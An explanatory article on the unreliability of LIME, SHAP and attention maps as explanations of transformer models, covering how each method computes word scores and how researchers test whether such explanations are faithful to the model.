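# Why LIME, SHAP and attention maps are unreliable explanations of transformer models

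## What do LIME, SHAP and attention maps claim to show?

LIME, SHAP and attention maps are methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. When applied to text, each method gives every word a number, which people read as the word's contribution to the output. Software usually displays these numbers as coloured highlighting. If a classifier labels a film review as negative, the highlighting supposedly shows which words led to that label.

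LIME, SHAP and attention maps all give local explanations, which *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines as accounts of how a model reached its prediction on one specific input. A global explanation describes how the model works overall. The scores these three methods produce are *attributions*. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines attribution for transformers as one score per input position, with a plus or minus sign if the method separates tokens that raised the prediction from tokens that lowered it.

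LIME, SHAP and attention maps are all older than the transformer, the neural-network design behind practically all current language models. Attention maps date from 2014, LIME from 2016 and SHAP from May 2017, a month before the first transformer paper. All three are still in use. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes Shapley-based and attention-based scores as prevalent for highlighting tokens, and *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) includes versions of both in its comparison. Researchers have argued for years over how far to trust these methods' results.

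### From a sentence to a prediction

Suppose a transformer that sorts reviews into positive and negative receives the review "The film was not good". Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or word fragments. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for translation, with a shared English–German vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens. The model replaces each token with an *embedding*, a list of numbers learned in training (512 in that first model). It then adds a second list that depends on the token's position, because nothing else in the original design records word order. BERT, a 2018 Google model on which many text classifiers build, also puts a special classification token at the front of every text. This token stands for no word, and the classifier bases its verdict on the token's final list of numbers, or vector.

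The vectors pass through a stack of layers, six in the encoder of the first transformer and 24 in the larger version of BERT. Every layer has an attention step, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token separately.

The attention step consists of several *heads* running in parallel, each with its own learned matrices. A head multiplies every token's current vector by three of these matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. To update token $i$, it takes the dot product of that token's query $q_i$ with the key $k_j$ of each token $j$, divides by the square root of $d$, the number of entries in a key, and turns the results into shares with the softmax function:

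$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m/\sqrt{d})}$$

The number $\alpha_{ij}$ is the *attention weight*: the share, between 0 and 1, that token $j$ receives in the update of token $i$. The shares for one update always add up to 1. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0 after the division, their weights come to about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then mixes the *value vectors* $v_j$ in these proportions and multiplies the mixture by one more matrix, $W_O$:

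$$o_i = \Big(\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

In BERT the sum runs over the whole text, while in a model that generates text it runs only over the token itself and the ones before it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) gives the same formula for present-day language models, leaving aside normalisation and the encoding of position. The sum includes both a weight and a value vector for every token, but an attention map shows only the weight.

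The layer adds the outputs of all its heads to the vector that the token already had. This is the *residual connection*, and its effect is that the old vector survives with the update on top of it. Next comes the feed-forward network, which multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function and multiplies by a second matrix; the layer adds this result too. With $x_i$ for the vector of token $i$ on entering the layer and $o_i^h$ for the output of head $h$, and with normalisation left out:

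$$x_i^{\text{mid}} = x_i + \sum_h o_i^h, \qquad x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i^{\text{mid}} + \text{FFN}(x_i^{\text{mid}})$$

*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the running total as a "residual stream", to which every component adds something. Transformers have kept these additions since 2017, but other details have changed. The first transformer used a non-linear function that set negative numbers to zero, and it normalised each vector after a step. The current design described in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a gated feed-forward network and normalises before each step.

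After the last layer, a text generator multiplies the final token's vector by a matrix with one column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A review classifier needs only two scores, one for "positive" and one for "negative". Subtracting the negative score from the positive one gives the *log odds*, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Log odds of 0 mean an even chance. At +2 the model gives "positive" a probability of about 88 per cent, and at −2 about 12 per cent.

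### Attention maps

Attention began as a fix for neural translation systems that compressed the entire source sentence into one fixed-length vector and generated the translation from it, which worked badly for long sentences. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) had their system compute a new weighted sum over all source positions for each word it generated. They then plotted the weights as a grid, with the English words along one side, the French along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. Where "European Economic Area" became "zone économique européenne", the bright squares matched "zone" with "Area", "économique" with "Economic", and "européenne" with "European". They wrote that the grids showed "which positions in the source sentence were considered more important".

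Attention maps caught on as explanations because the model already computes the weights, and in translation those weights linked the words a bilingual reader would expect. Vaswani and colleagues, whose design relies on attention throughout, mentioned as a side benefit that "self-attention could yield more interpretable models" and included examples in an appendix.

A transformer, however, produces many square grids for each text, one per attention head. Row $i$ of each grid holds the weights used to update token $i$. *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (Vig, 2019) counted 384 grids per text for the larger BERT, which has 24 layers of 16 heads. It also presented BertViz, a free tool that draws the weights as lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights. Some of the patterns are easy to read. In one head of GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator,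 every word attended to the word before it. In another, "She" attended strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor", which Vig took as a possible source of gender bias in the model. Vig also warned, citing the first critics, that attention might be of limited value for explaining individual predictions.

Nobody can use 384 grids as an explanation of one verdict, so practitioners usually compress them into one score per token. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) catalogues the ways of doing this. The first step combines the heads within each layer, most often by averaging their grids. The second combines the layers into a single grid, by averaging or multiplying. The last step reads one number per token off that grid. For a classifier, these numbers commonly come from the classification token's row, which holds the weights with which that token drew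 on every other token. The alternatives are the classification token's column, or the mean or maximum of each token's column.

Each of these steps is a choice. If one head gives "not" a weight of 0.9 and another gives it 0.1, the average is 0.5, which neither head assigned, while the maximum is 0.9, which discards the lower weight. Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024), in *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, point out that averages and maxima over the heads can lead to very different explanations. Mylonas and colleagues, who also allow for selecting a single head or layer, count $(2+H)(2+M) \times 4$ possible maps for a model with $H$ heads per layer and $M$ layers, or 1,872 for BERT-large.

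Another weakness of averaging over layers is that vectors in the upper layers no longer correspond to single words. After one attention step, the vector at the position of "good" already contains information from "not". *Attention rollout*, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020), tries to trace the scores back to the original words. It averages the heads in each layer, adds weights for the residual connections, and multiplies the grids of successive layers together. This multiplication sums over all the paths by which information could pass from a given input token to a given position higher up.

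Attention scores are never negative, however one compresses them, because they come from a softmax. An attention map can therefore mark "not" as important, but it can't mark it as evidence against a positive verdict. Mylonas and colleagues tried leaving out the softmax for this reason. The weights are, strictly, mixing proportions, and nothing in the formula guarantees that they measure importance for the final output.

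### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) bases the method on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. LIME changes that input many times, records the outputs, and fits a simple *surrogate model* that imitates the complex one nearby. For text, the surrogate is an *additive model*, which sums a constant and one fixed contribution for each word present.

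*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2021) describes the procedure that the standard LIME code follows for a text with $d$ distinct words.

1. Draw a number $s$ at random between 1 and $d$, pick $s$ of the distinct words at random, and delete them wherever they occur. If "good" stands in the review ten times, all ten go.
2. Do this 5,000 times. Each changed copy of the text is a *perturbation*, and a row of ones and zeros, $z$, records which words are still in it.
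3. Run the model on every perturbation and note the probability $y$ that it gives to the class in question.
4. Give each perturbation a weight $\pi$ according to its closeness to the original. The code measures closeness by the cosine distance between the row of ones and zeros and a row of ones only, which turns out to depend on nothing but the fraction $t$ of words deleted:

$$\pi = \exp\!\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

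5. Find the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise the weighted squared error of the surrogate, plus a small penalty on large coefficients (this is weighted ridge regression):

$$\sum_{i} \pi_i \Big(y_i - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

The constant $\nu$ sets how wide the neighbourhood is. At its default value of 0.25, a copy missing a tenth of its words gets a weight of about 0.98, one missing half gets 0.50, and one missing nine-tenths gets 0.02. The penalty hardly matters in practice, because the default $\lambda$ is 1 and the error term is much larger with 5,000 perturbations and a few dozen words.

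The coefficients are the explanation. A display typically shows the largest few, with one colour for words that raised the probability and another for words that lowered it. The original version first selects a limited number of words so that a person can understand the result.

A coefficient of 0.2 for "good" appears to mean that the presence of "good" adds 0.2 to the probability of a positive verdict, whatever other words are there. This is true of the surrogate by construction, but whether it is true of the model depends on how well the surrogate imitates it, a property known as *fidelity*. Lopardo and colleagues give a more exact reading when there are many perturbations and the neighbourhood is wide. A word's coefficient is then three times the difference between the model's average output over perturbations that keep the word and the mean of the corresponding averages for all the words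 in the text. So a LIME score compares averages over texts with words randomly removed. Ribeiro and colleagues aimed for explanations that are "locally faithful", but conceded that a faithful linear surrogate may not exist if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggested measuring the fit on the perturbations and showing it to the user.

LIME's best-known text example shows how the method can expose a flawed classifier. The classifier, which was not a transformer, was trained to distinguish postings about Christianity from postings about atheism, and it labelled 94 per cent of the held-out test texts correctly. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. The word "Posting" occurred in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. Despite its high test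 accuracy, the classifier would fail on text from elsewhere.

Mardaoui and Garreau attribute much of LIME's popularity to its being model-agnostic, which means a user doesn't need to know a model's architecture and only has to be able to query the model many times. The explanations are also intuitive. When transformers arrived, LIME could be used on them without adaptation.

### SHAP

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also scores each word by running the model on texts with words missing, but it calculates the scores with a formula from game theory. Lloyd Shapley devised the formula in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among people who contributed unequally. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes the value as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". SHAP treats the words as the players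 and the model's output as the proceeds.

The method needs a rule $v(S)$, called the *coalition function*, that gives the model's output when only the words in the set $S$ are kept. A transformer has no setting for "word absent", so each removed word must be either replaced, for example with a mask token, or deleted. This choice is the *baseline*. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) defines $v(S)$ as the model's average output given only the kept inputs, and offers approximations because that average is rarely available.

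Given $v$, the Shapley value of word $i$ in a text with the set of words $N$, $n$ in number, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is the change in the output when word $i$ joins the words in $S$. The fraction in front comes from adding the words to an empty text one at a time, in random order, each in its original position. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ have exactly the words in $S$ added before $i$, and the fraction is their share of the total. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output when word $i$ is added, taken over all possible orders.

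A two-word text illustrates this. Suppose a review classifier gives log odds of a positive verdict of 0 for an empty text, −1 for "not" alone, +2 for "good" alone, and −2 for "not good". These numbers are invented, but a competent classifier would give similar ones. The two words can be added to the empty text in two orders.

| Order of arrival | Change when "not" arrives | Change when "good" arrives |
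|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 to −1: **−1** | −1 to −2: **−1** |
| "good", then "not" | +2 to −2: **−4** | 0 to +2: **+2** |
| Average (Shapley value) | **−2.5** | **+0.5** |

The scores add up to −2, the log odds for the full text, as Shapley values always do when the empty text scores 0. SHAP would report that "not" lowered the log odds by 2.5 and "good" raised them by 0.5. But "good" doesn't change the output by +0.5 in either order. It adds 2 when it stands alone and subtracts 1 when "not" is already there, and its score is the average of these two effects. The effects differ because the words *interact*. Together they change the output by −2, while their separate effects sum to +1.

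For longer texts the full calculation soon becomes impossible. Twenty words have more than a million subsets, and each needs a run of the model. KernelSHAP, the estimation procedure that Lundberg and Lee proposed for models of any kind, gets round this with a regression much like LIME's. It samples some of the subsets, runs the model on each, and fits an additive model by weighted least squares. The difference lies in the weights. A subset that keeps $k$ of the $n$ words gets

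$$\pi(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)}$$

For a text of ten words, this weight is 0.1 for any subset with one word or nine, and about 0.0014 for any subset with five, a factor of 70. Nearly empty and nearly complete texts therefore get the most weight, whereas LIME favours only nearly complete ones. The formula gives the empty text and the full text infinite weight, so in practice the program requires the constant to equal the output for the empty text, and the constant plus all the scores to equal the output for the full text. Lundberg and Lee proved that with these weights, a regression over all subsets returns the exact Shapley values, which for "not good" are −2.5 and +0.5. A regression over a sample of subsets only estimates them.

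Lundberg and Lee list three earlier methods that applied Shapley's formula to a model's predictions. Their own contribution was to show that LIME and several other techniques are additive models of the same form, and that only one set of scores of this form satisfies three conditions they argued any attribution should meet. The proof builds on game theorists' earlier uniqueness results for Shapley's formula. According to *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), SHAP offered a more principled framework than LIME and became widely adopted for text. *Learning to Explain* (2026) also mentions SHAP's formal guarantees and the advantage, shared with LIME, of needing only a model's inputs and outputs. Palikhe, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent AI*, found SHAP still in wide use for language models, despite the computation it requires and the lack of a settled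 way to choose the baseline.

Gradient methods, which are often compared with these three, compute how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each token's embedding instead of deleting tokens. They then reduce the result to one number per token, for instance by taking the dot product of the gradient and the embedding. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation are the best-known developments of this approach.

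### Faithful and plausible explanations

A score can be calculated exactly as defined and still mislead a reader about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish between faithful and plausible explanations. An explanation is *faithful* if it accurately reflects what the model relied on and *plausible* if it convinces people, and it can be one without the other. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with no explanation.

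An explanation can help people make better decisions even if it doesn't show how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would look silly and warn them not to trust the wrong answers. But by design, the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached those answers.

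By this distinction, some of the early evidence for these methods looks thin. Bahdanau and colleagues reported that their alignments agreed well with intuition, and Lundberg and Lee reported that SHAP values matched human intuition better than rival scores did in user studies. Both findings concern plausibility, and Jacovi and Goldberg name the SHAP paper among those that conflate the two qualities. The newsgroup example is better evidence because the explanation was so implausible. "Posting" is an absurd reason for calling a text atheist, so the support for this explanation comes from the count of that word in the training data and not from anyone's intuition.

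Jacovi and Goldberg call strict faithfulness a "unicorn" because they don't expect any method to achieve it. An explanation short enough to read has to leave out most of what the model computed, so every method will go wrong on some inputs, and a critic can always find one. They want researchers to establish how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks, and on which inputs.

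## How can an explanation be tested when the model's reasons are unknown?

Testing a classifier's accuracy is simple because people have already labelled the test texts, but nobody can label a trained model's reasons in the same way. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) point out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that anyone who already knew what a model relied on would not need a method to estimate it.

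Researchers test explanations indirectly, by predicting what should happen if an explanation is faithful and checking whether it does. For example, the model's confidence should drop when the highlighted words are removed. Every test relies on an assumption about what it means for a word to matter. These assumptions differ, so a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

Many users do not test whether an explanation is faithful. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with explanation methods. About 44 per cent said they had struggled to know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24 per cent had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. The most common check, also at 44 per cent, was to compare the explanation with expert knowledge, which mostly measures plausibility.

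### Deleting the highest-scored words

If a model relied on certain words, deleting them should change its output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures. Write $m(x)$ for the probability that the model gives to its predicted class on the text $x$, $r$ for the highlighted words, and $x \setminus r$ for the text without them:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x) - m(x \setminus r), \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x) - m(r)$$

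If an explanation identifies the words the model relied on, removing them should lower the model's confidence, so comprehensiveness should be high. Sufficiency should be low because those words alone should produce roughly the same output.

For instance, the log odds from the invented "not good" classifier in the SHAP example convert to a 0.88 probability of a negative verdict for "not good", 0.73 for "not" alone and 0.12 for "good" alone.

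| Highlighted word | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| "not" | 0.88 − 0.12 = **0.76** | 0.88 − 0.73 = **0.15** |
| "good" | 0.88 − 0.73 = **0.15** | 0.88 − 0.12 = **0.76** |

An explanation that highlights "not" scores best on both measures. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the highest-scoring 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens in turn and average the results. They also report the same average for random scores, because deleting half of a text usually changes the output, whichever half is removed.

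The test fails when words are redundant. Suppose a classifier is 95 per cent sure that "awful and dreadful" is negative, and 94 per cent sure when either adjective is removed. An explanation that highlights only one of them then gets a comprehensiveness score of 0.01, even if the model used both.

A large drop can mislead too, because a text with missing words is unlike anything in the training data, and the model may fail for that reason alone. When Hooker and colleagues replaced a random 90 per cent of the pixels in each picture with a constant value, an image classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68 per cent to 0.5 per cent. They then trained the same architecture from scratch on pictures damaged in the same way, and it reached 63.53 per cent. Most of the information needed for the task was still in the pictures, so the original model's drop in accuracy was weak evidence of which pixels had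 been important.

### Retraining the model after the deletion

Hooker and colleagues made retraining part of the test, which they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Score every part of every input, in both the training set and the test set.
2. Replace the highest-scored fraction with an uninformative value.
3. Train new models from scratch on the altered training set (they trained five each time) and measure their accuracy on the altered test set.
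4. Repeat for larger fractions, and compare the results with those for random removal.

A test of the procedure used artificial data with 16 features, only four of which carried information about the answer. Features were removed in the order given by the worst possible ranking, which put the 12 useless ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 useless features, 75 per cent of the total, had been removed.

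If the retrained model's accuracy falls further than it does after random removal, the scores mark informative parts of the input. If it doesn't, the scores may be wrong, or another part of the input may carry the same information. *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* (Madsen, Meade and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the second possibility with the review "The movie is great. I really liked it." If "great" is masked, a retrained model can still get the answer from "liked". The paper's *recursive* version of the test recomputes the scores with the retrained model after each round of masking. A faithful method should then give "liked" a high score, so that it is masked in the next round.

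Madsen and colleagues summarised each curve in one number. Zero means that masking the highest-scored tokens lowered the model's performance no more than masking random ones, and 100 per cent means that performance fell at once to its level on fully masked text. For RoBERTa, a 2019 variant of BERT, integrated gradients scored 57 per cent on a task about whether one sentence follows from another. On an artificial question-answering task it scored −28 per cent, worse than random, while plain gradients scored 34 per cent. No method was best in every case, and they concluded that faithfulness has to be measured separately for each model and task.

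ROAR requires a lot of computation, especially for LIME and SHAP, because it needs an explanation for every text in the dataset. The recursive version needs a new set after every round. Madsen and colleagues considered this infeasible for SHAP, and on RoBERTa they tested only gradient methods.

The deletions can also leak the label to the retrained model. Suppose an explanation correctly identifies "bad" as evidence for a negative label, so the experimenters mask it in negative reviews. In the altered dataset, "bad" appears mainly in positive reviews, and the retrained model can learn to treat it as a sign of praise. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful.

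More seriously, retraining produces a different model from the one being explained. Madsen and colleagues accept that their test evaluates an architecture on a task rather than any particular trained model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) shows that explanations can score better on ROAR even after losing all information about the model. For example, each input might consist of two coin flips, with the first coin as the correct label. An explanation marks the first coin for some models and the second coin for others. Changing every explanation to mark the first coin makes them identical for all models, so they contain no information about any of them. Yet their ROAR score improves, because ROAR now always removes the coin that determines the label.

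Song and colleagues found the same effect in real image classifiers. They blurred attribution maps with a standard filter that had no access to the model or the picture, so it couldn't add information about either. Blurring improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons. With a blurred map, ROAR removes pixels in solid patches, which destroys more of a picture than removing the same number of scattered pixels. These experiments didn't show the same for text, but the coin example doesn't depend on pictures. ROAR measures how much the removed parts reveal about the label, which may include information the model didn't use.

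*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids switching models by fine-tuning the model on partly masked texts in advance. The model can then handle masked inputs, so researchers can run the recursive deletion test on it without retraining. They also check at each step that the masked text still resembles what the model was trained on. This works for people who train their own classifier, but not for a finished model that somebody else trained differently.

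### Planting the decisive word

Another approach is to create a known answer to check explanations against. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) hid a simple rule in a dataset, trained classifiers on that data, and checked whether explanations pointed to the words in the rule.

They started from three English datasets, two of film reviews and one of comments labelled as toxic or harmless. To each they added copies of existing texts, equal to 20 per cent of the original data, with invented tokens inserted at random places and labels that followed the rule. There were three kinds of rule:

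- **Single token:** one invented token means label 0 and another means label 1.
- **Token in context:** the same tokens determine the label, but only if a third invented token is also present.
- **Ordered pair:** both tokens are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

Two checks confirmed that a model had learned the rule. First, the model had to classify almost every text correctly in a test set where every text contained the planted tokens. The BERT classifiers averaged 99.9 per cent accuracy. Second, a model trained only on the original data had to do no better than chance on the same texts. It scored 50 per cent, so nothing else in those texts could explain the first model's success.

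Bastings and colleagues then counted how many of the planted tokens each method ranked first (for single-token rules) or in the top two (for the others). These are some of the results for BERT on single-sentence film reviews, where 1.00 means the method always found every planted token.

| Method | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length of the vector | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
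| Gradient, mean of the entries | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times embedding | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 perturbations | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradients and differ only in how they turn a list of numbers into one score, yet one result is nearly perfect and the other is poor. LIME was also sensitive to its settings. For the single-token rule in the toxicity data, it scored 0.67 with 100 perturbations and 0.98 with 1,000. In the table, LIME replaces removed words with BERT's token for unknown words. Using the mask token instead lowered its middle score from 0.88 to 0.62.

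LIME did worse when the rule involved two tokens. In the toxicity data, it found the token every time when the rule used a single token, but it scored only 0.59 when the rule used a token in context, little better than if it had found just one of the two tokens.

The results also depended on the architecture. In an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word, the length of the gradient scored only about 0.5 on six of the nine combinations of dataset and rule. Gradient times embedding, which did poorly on BERT, found the single planted token every time. A result for BERT may therefore not hold for a current language model. Bastings and colleagues also didn't test SHAP or attention.

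Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the other tests they reviewed, but they object that a model may behave quite differently on texts without a planted cue. The invented tokens are also unusually clear evidence, unlike most words in real reviews. The test is more informative when a method fails, because there is little reason to trust a method with subtler cases if it can't find a word that decides the output by itself.

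### Randomising the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, a 2018 paper by Adebayo and colleagues, introduced a test that doesn't require knowing the correct explanation or deleting parts of the input. It replaces a trained model's learned weights with random numbers and computes the explanation again. The randomised model has learned nothing, so the explanation should change if the original reflected what the trained model had learned. A variant trains a model on randomised labels and compares its explanations with those of a model trained on the real labels.

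The test catches methods whose output depends on the input but not on the model. For instance, an edge detector outlines the objects in a picture, which can look like a convincing explanation of an image classifier, but the outlines would stay the same however the classifier's weights changed. Hooker and colleagues used an edge detector as a control for this reason.

LIME and SHAP can easily pass a test that checks whether an explanation changes when the model's weights are replaced. Both calculate their scores from the model's outputs, so new weights change the scores almost automatically. Attention weights also come from the learned matrices and will usually change with them. A changed explanation isn't necessarily correct, because a program that used the model's weights to choose words arbitrarily would also pass.

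### Asking people to predict the model

Explanations are for people, so it seems natural to test them on people. Having people predict what the model will do measures whether an explanation taught them anything about it. If they are asked instead whether the explanation is helpful or convincing, their answers measure its plausibility.

In a prediction test, participants usually study some texts with the model's outputs and explanations, then predict the model's outputs for new texts. A second group does the same without explanations, and the difference in accuracy between the groups measures the benefit of the explanations. The new texts must not be highlighted, because colours for "positive" and "negative" would reveal the model's output. They should also include texts that the model gets wrong. Otherwise participants can score well by classifying the texts themselves, without having learned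 anything about the model.

The result of even a well-designed prediction test depends on both the explanation and its readers. A faithful explanation may fail because it is too complicated for them to use, while a crude one may succeed because it conveys the one pattern in the model's behavior that matters in the test.

People's ratings of an explanation are a poor substitute for testing it. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) asked 136 people to judge an AI system's answers to questions about a passage, though not to predict those answers. Half the answers were wrong by design. Participants who trusted the AI more and were more satisfied with the explanations did worse. Highlights from integrated gradients got the lowest ratings for helpfulness, quality, satisfaction and trust, yet the people who saw them performed best on average. However, the differences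 in performance between types of explanation were not statistically significant, and participants could do better by distrusting a system that was wrong half the time.

Pafla and colleagues also cite a review that screened hundreds of studies and found only nine with suitable controls. Across those nine, adding explanations to an AI system's advice had no significant effect on how well people performed classification tasks. User studies remain rare in machine learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues examined 617 explainability papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that 56 per cent claimed to evaluate faithfulness and 11 per cent included a user study. They want researchers to measure whether explanations help people perform a specific task better.

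### Testing explanations of generated text

Most of these tests were designed for classifiers with a handful of possible outputs. A text generator gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and does so again for each token it writes. Zhao and Shan adapted the deletion test to this situation in 2024. They keep each token of the prompt with a probability equal to its attribution score, which must lie between 0 and 1, and set the embeddings of the others to zero. They then measure the distance $D$ between the model's next-token probabilities before and after. For comprehensiveness they reverse the procedure and remove each token with a probability equal to its score. With $D_0$ for the distance when every embedding is zero, the two measures are

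$$\text{soft sufficiency} = \frac{\max(0,\; D_0 - D_{\text{keep}})}{D_0}, \qquad \text{soft comprehensiveness} = \frac{D_{\text{remove}}}{D_0}$$

High values are good for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found a flaw in this scheme. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more of the text, and a model that sees more of the text behaves more as it did before. On film reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, integrated gradients, an established method, kept 18 words on average and reached a soft sufficiency of 0.089. Random scores kept 80 words and did better, reaching 0.132.

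Huang and Chan's correction makes every method keep the same expected share of the text, $\pi$. They raise a method's scores to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the scores average $\pi$. For example, scores of 0.8 and 0.6 would keep 70 per cent of a two-word text on average. Squaring them gives 0.64 and 0.36, which would keep half. The ranking of the words by score stays the same. Huang and Chan repeat the measurement for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

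Huang and Chan compared their new method, Grad-ELLM, with eight other sets of scores, one of them random, on two models and five datasets. The comparison did not include LIME or SHAP. Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, and no method clearly won on sufficiency. The margins over random scores were sometimes tiny. On one model, Grad-ELLM's average comprehensiveness was 0.520 and that of random scores was 0.499. Most methods beat random scores only when the test kept or removed more than half of the text. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the models need that much context or the methods rank the most important words in the wrong order.

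A fair comparison also requires that the methods answer the same question, which is harder to ensure for generated text. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". By the time it writes "noir", its input consists of the English sentence and the words "Le chien est". Those French words help to predict that an adjective comes next, but "black" is the reason for this particular adjective. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until their author has specified five things:

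- the **score** that the method explains, such as a token's probability or its logarithm;
- what the method **holds fixed**, for example the words already generated;
- the **output** in question, whether one token or a whole passage;
- the **process** of generation, since some models write from left to right and others fill in a masked text in stages;
- the **parts of the input** that can receive a score.

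Nguyen applied integrated gradients to a small language model answering 120 factual questions. When both the prompt and the words the model had already generated could receive attribution, the generated words received 29 per cent of the total and the question 25 per cent. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. A reader might conclude that the question hardly mattered, a mistake Nguyen calls the "self-attribution fallacy". When Nguyen held the generated words fixed and scored only the prompt, nearly half of the top five prompt tokens changed. Switching from a token's probability to its logarithm also reordered the prompt tokens substantially, even though the two always rise and fall together.

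A test should match these choices. The tester should alter only the parts that were eligible for a score, keep the rest fixed, and measure the same quantity that the method was used to explain. If the explanation concerns a whole passage, the tester should alter the prompt and recompute the probability of the original passage, rather than let the model write a new one. Nguyen used only one attribution method and short answers, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere, but anyone applying such a method to generated text has to make the same five choices.

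### Tests that resemble the methods they judge

In the ERASER comparison, LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. On a dataset of sentence pairs, it scored 0.437, against 0.180 for gradients, 0.105 for attention and 0.081 for random scores. But LIME and the test do almost the same thing. LIME gives high scores to words whose deletion lowers the probability of the predicted class, and the test deletes those words and measures how much that probability drops. A good result therefore confirms only that LIME can predict how deletions affect the model. If the model handles damaged text differently from whole text, the same error affects both the explanation and the test, so the test can't detect it.

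One could also search all sets of, say, five words for the set whose deletion lowers the probability most. No explanation of that length could score higher on comprehensiveness, regardless of how the model processes intact texts. Huang and Chan make a similar point about Value Zeroing, a method that scores a token by blanking out its representation and measuring the effect. They write that, in theory, it should be the upper bound in any deletion test based on probabilities. In a deletion test that counted changed verdicts instead, Value Zeroing still came first on Llama and second on Mistral. But in their test with a fixed share of text, its average comprehensiveness on one of the two models was slightly below that of random scores.

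Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, also had the advantage of being tuned on their new measure. It combines information from several layers, and they chose the number of layers that scored best for each dataset and model. Most of the competing methods ran with default settings.

Tests with planted shortcuts don't delete any words, and they ranked the methods differently from the deletion tests. On BERT, the length of the gradient beat LIME in all six pairings of a dataset with a two-token rule. The comparison with ERASER isn't exact, because DeYoung and colleagues used other datasets and, for the longest texts, a model without BERT. But the different ranking is reason enough not to judge LIME, or any other method that works by deleting words, by deletion tests alone.

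## Can one score per word describe a transformer?

LIME and SHAP both rely on additive models, which cannot represent how one word changes the effect of another. In such a model, "good" has the same score with or without "not" in the text.

The invented "not good" classifier gives an idea of what is lost when each word gets a single score. If its log odds for the four possible texts count equally, the additive model with the smallest total squared error has a constant of 0.75 and scores of −2.5 for "not" and +0.5 for "good".

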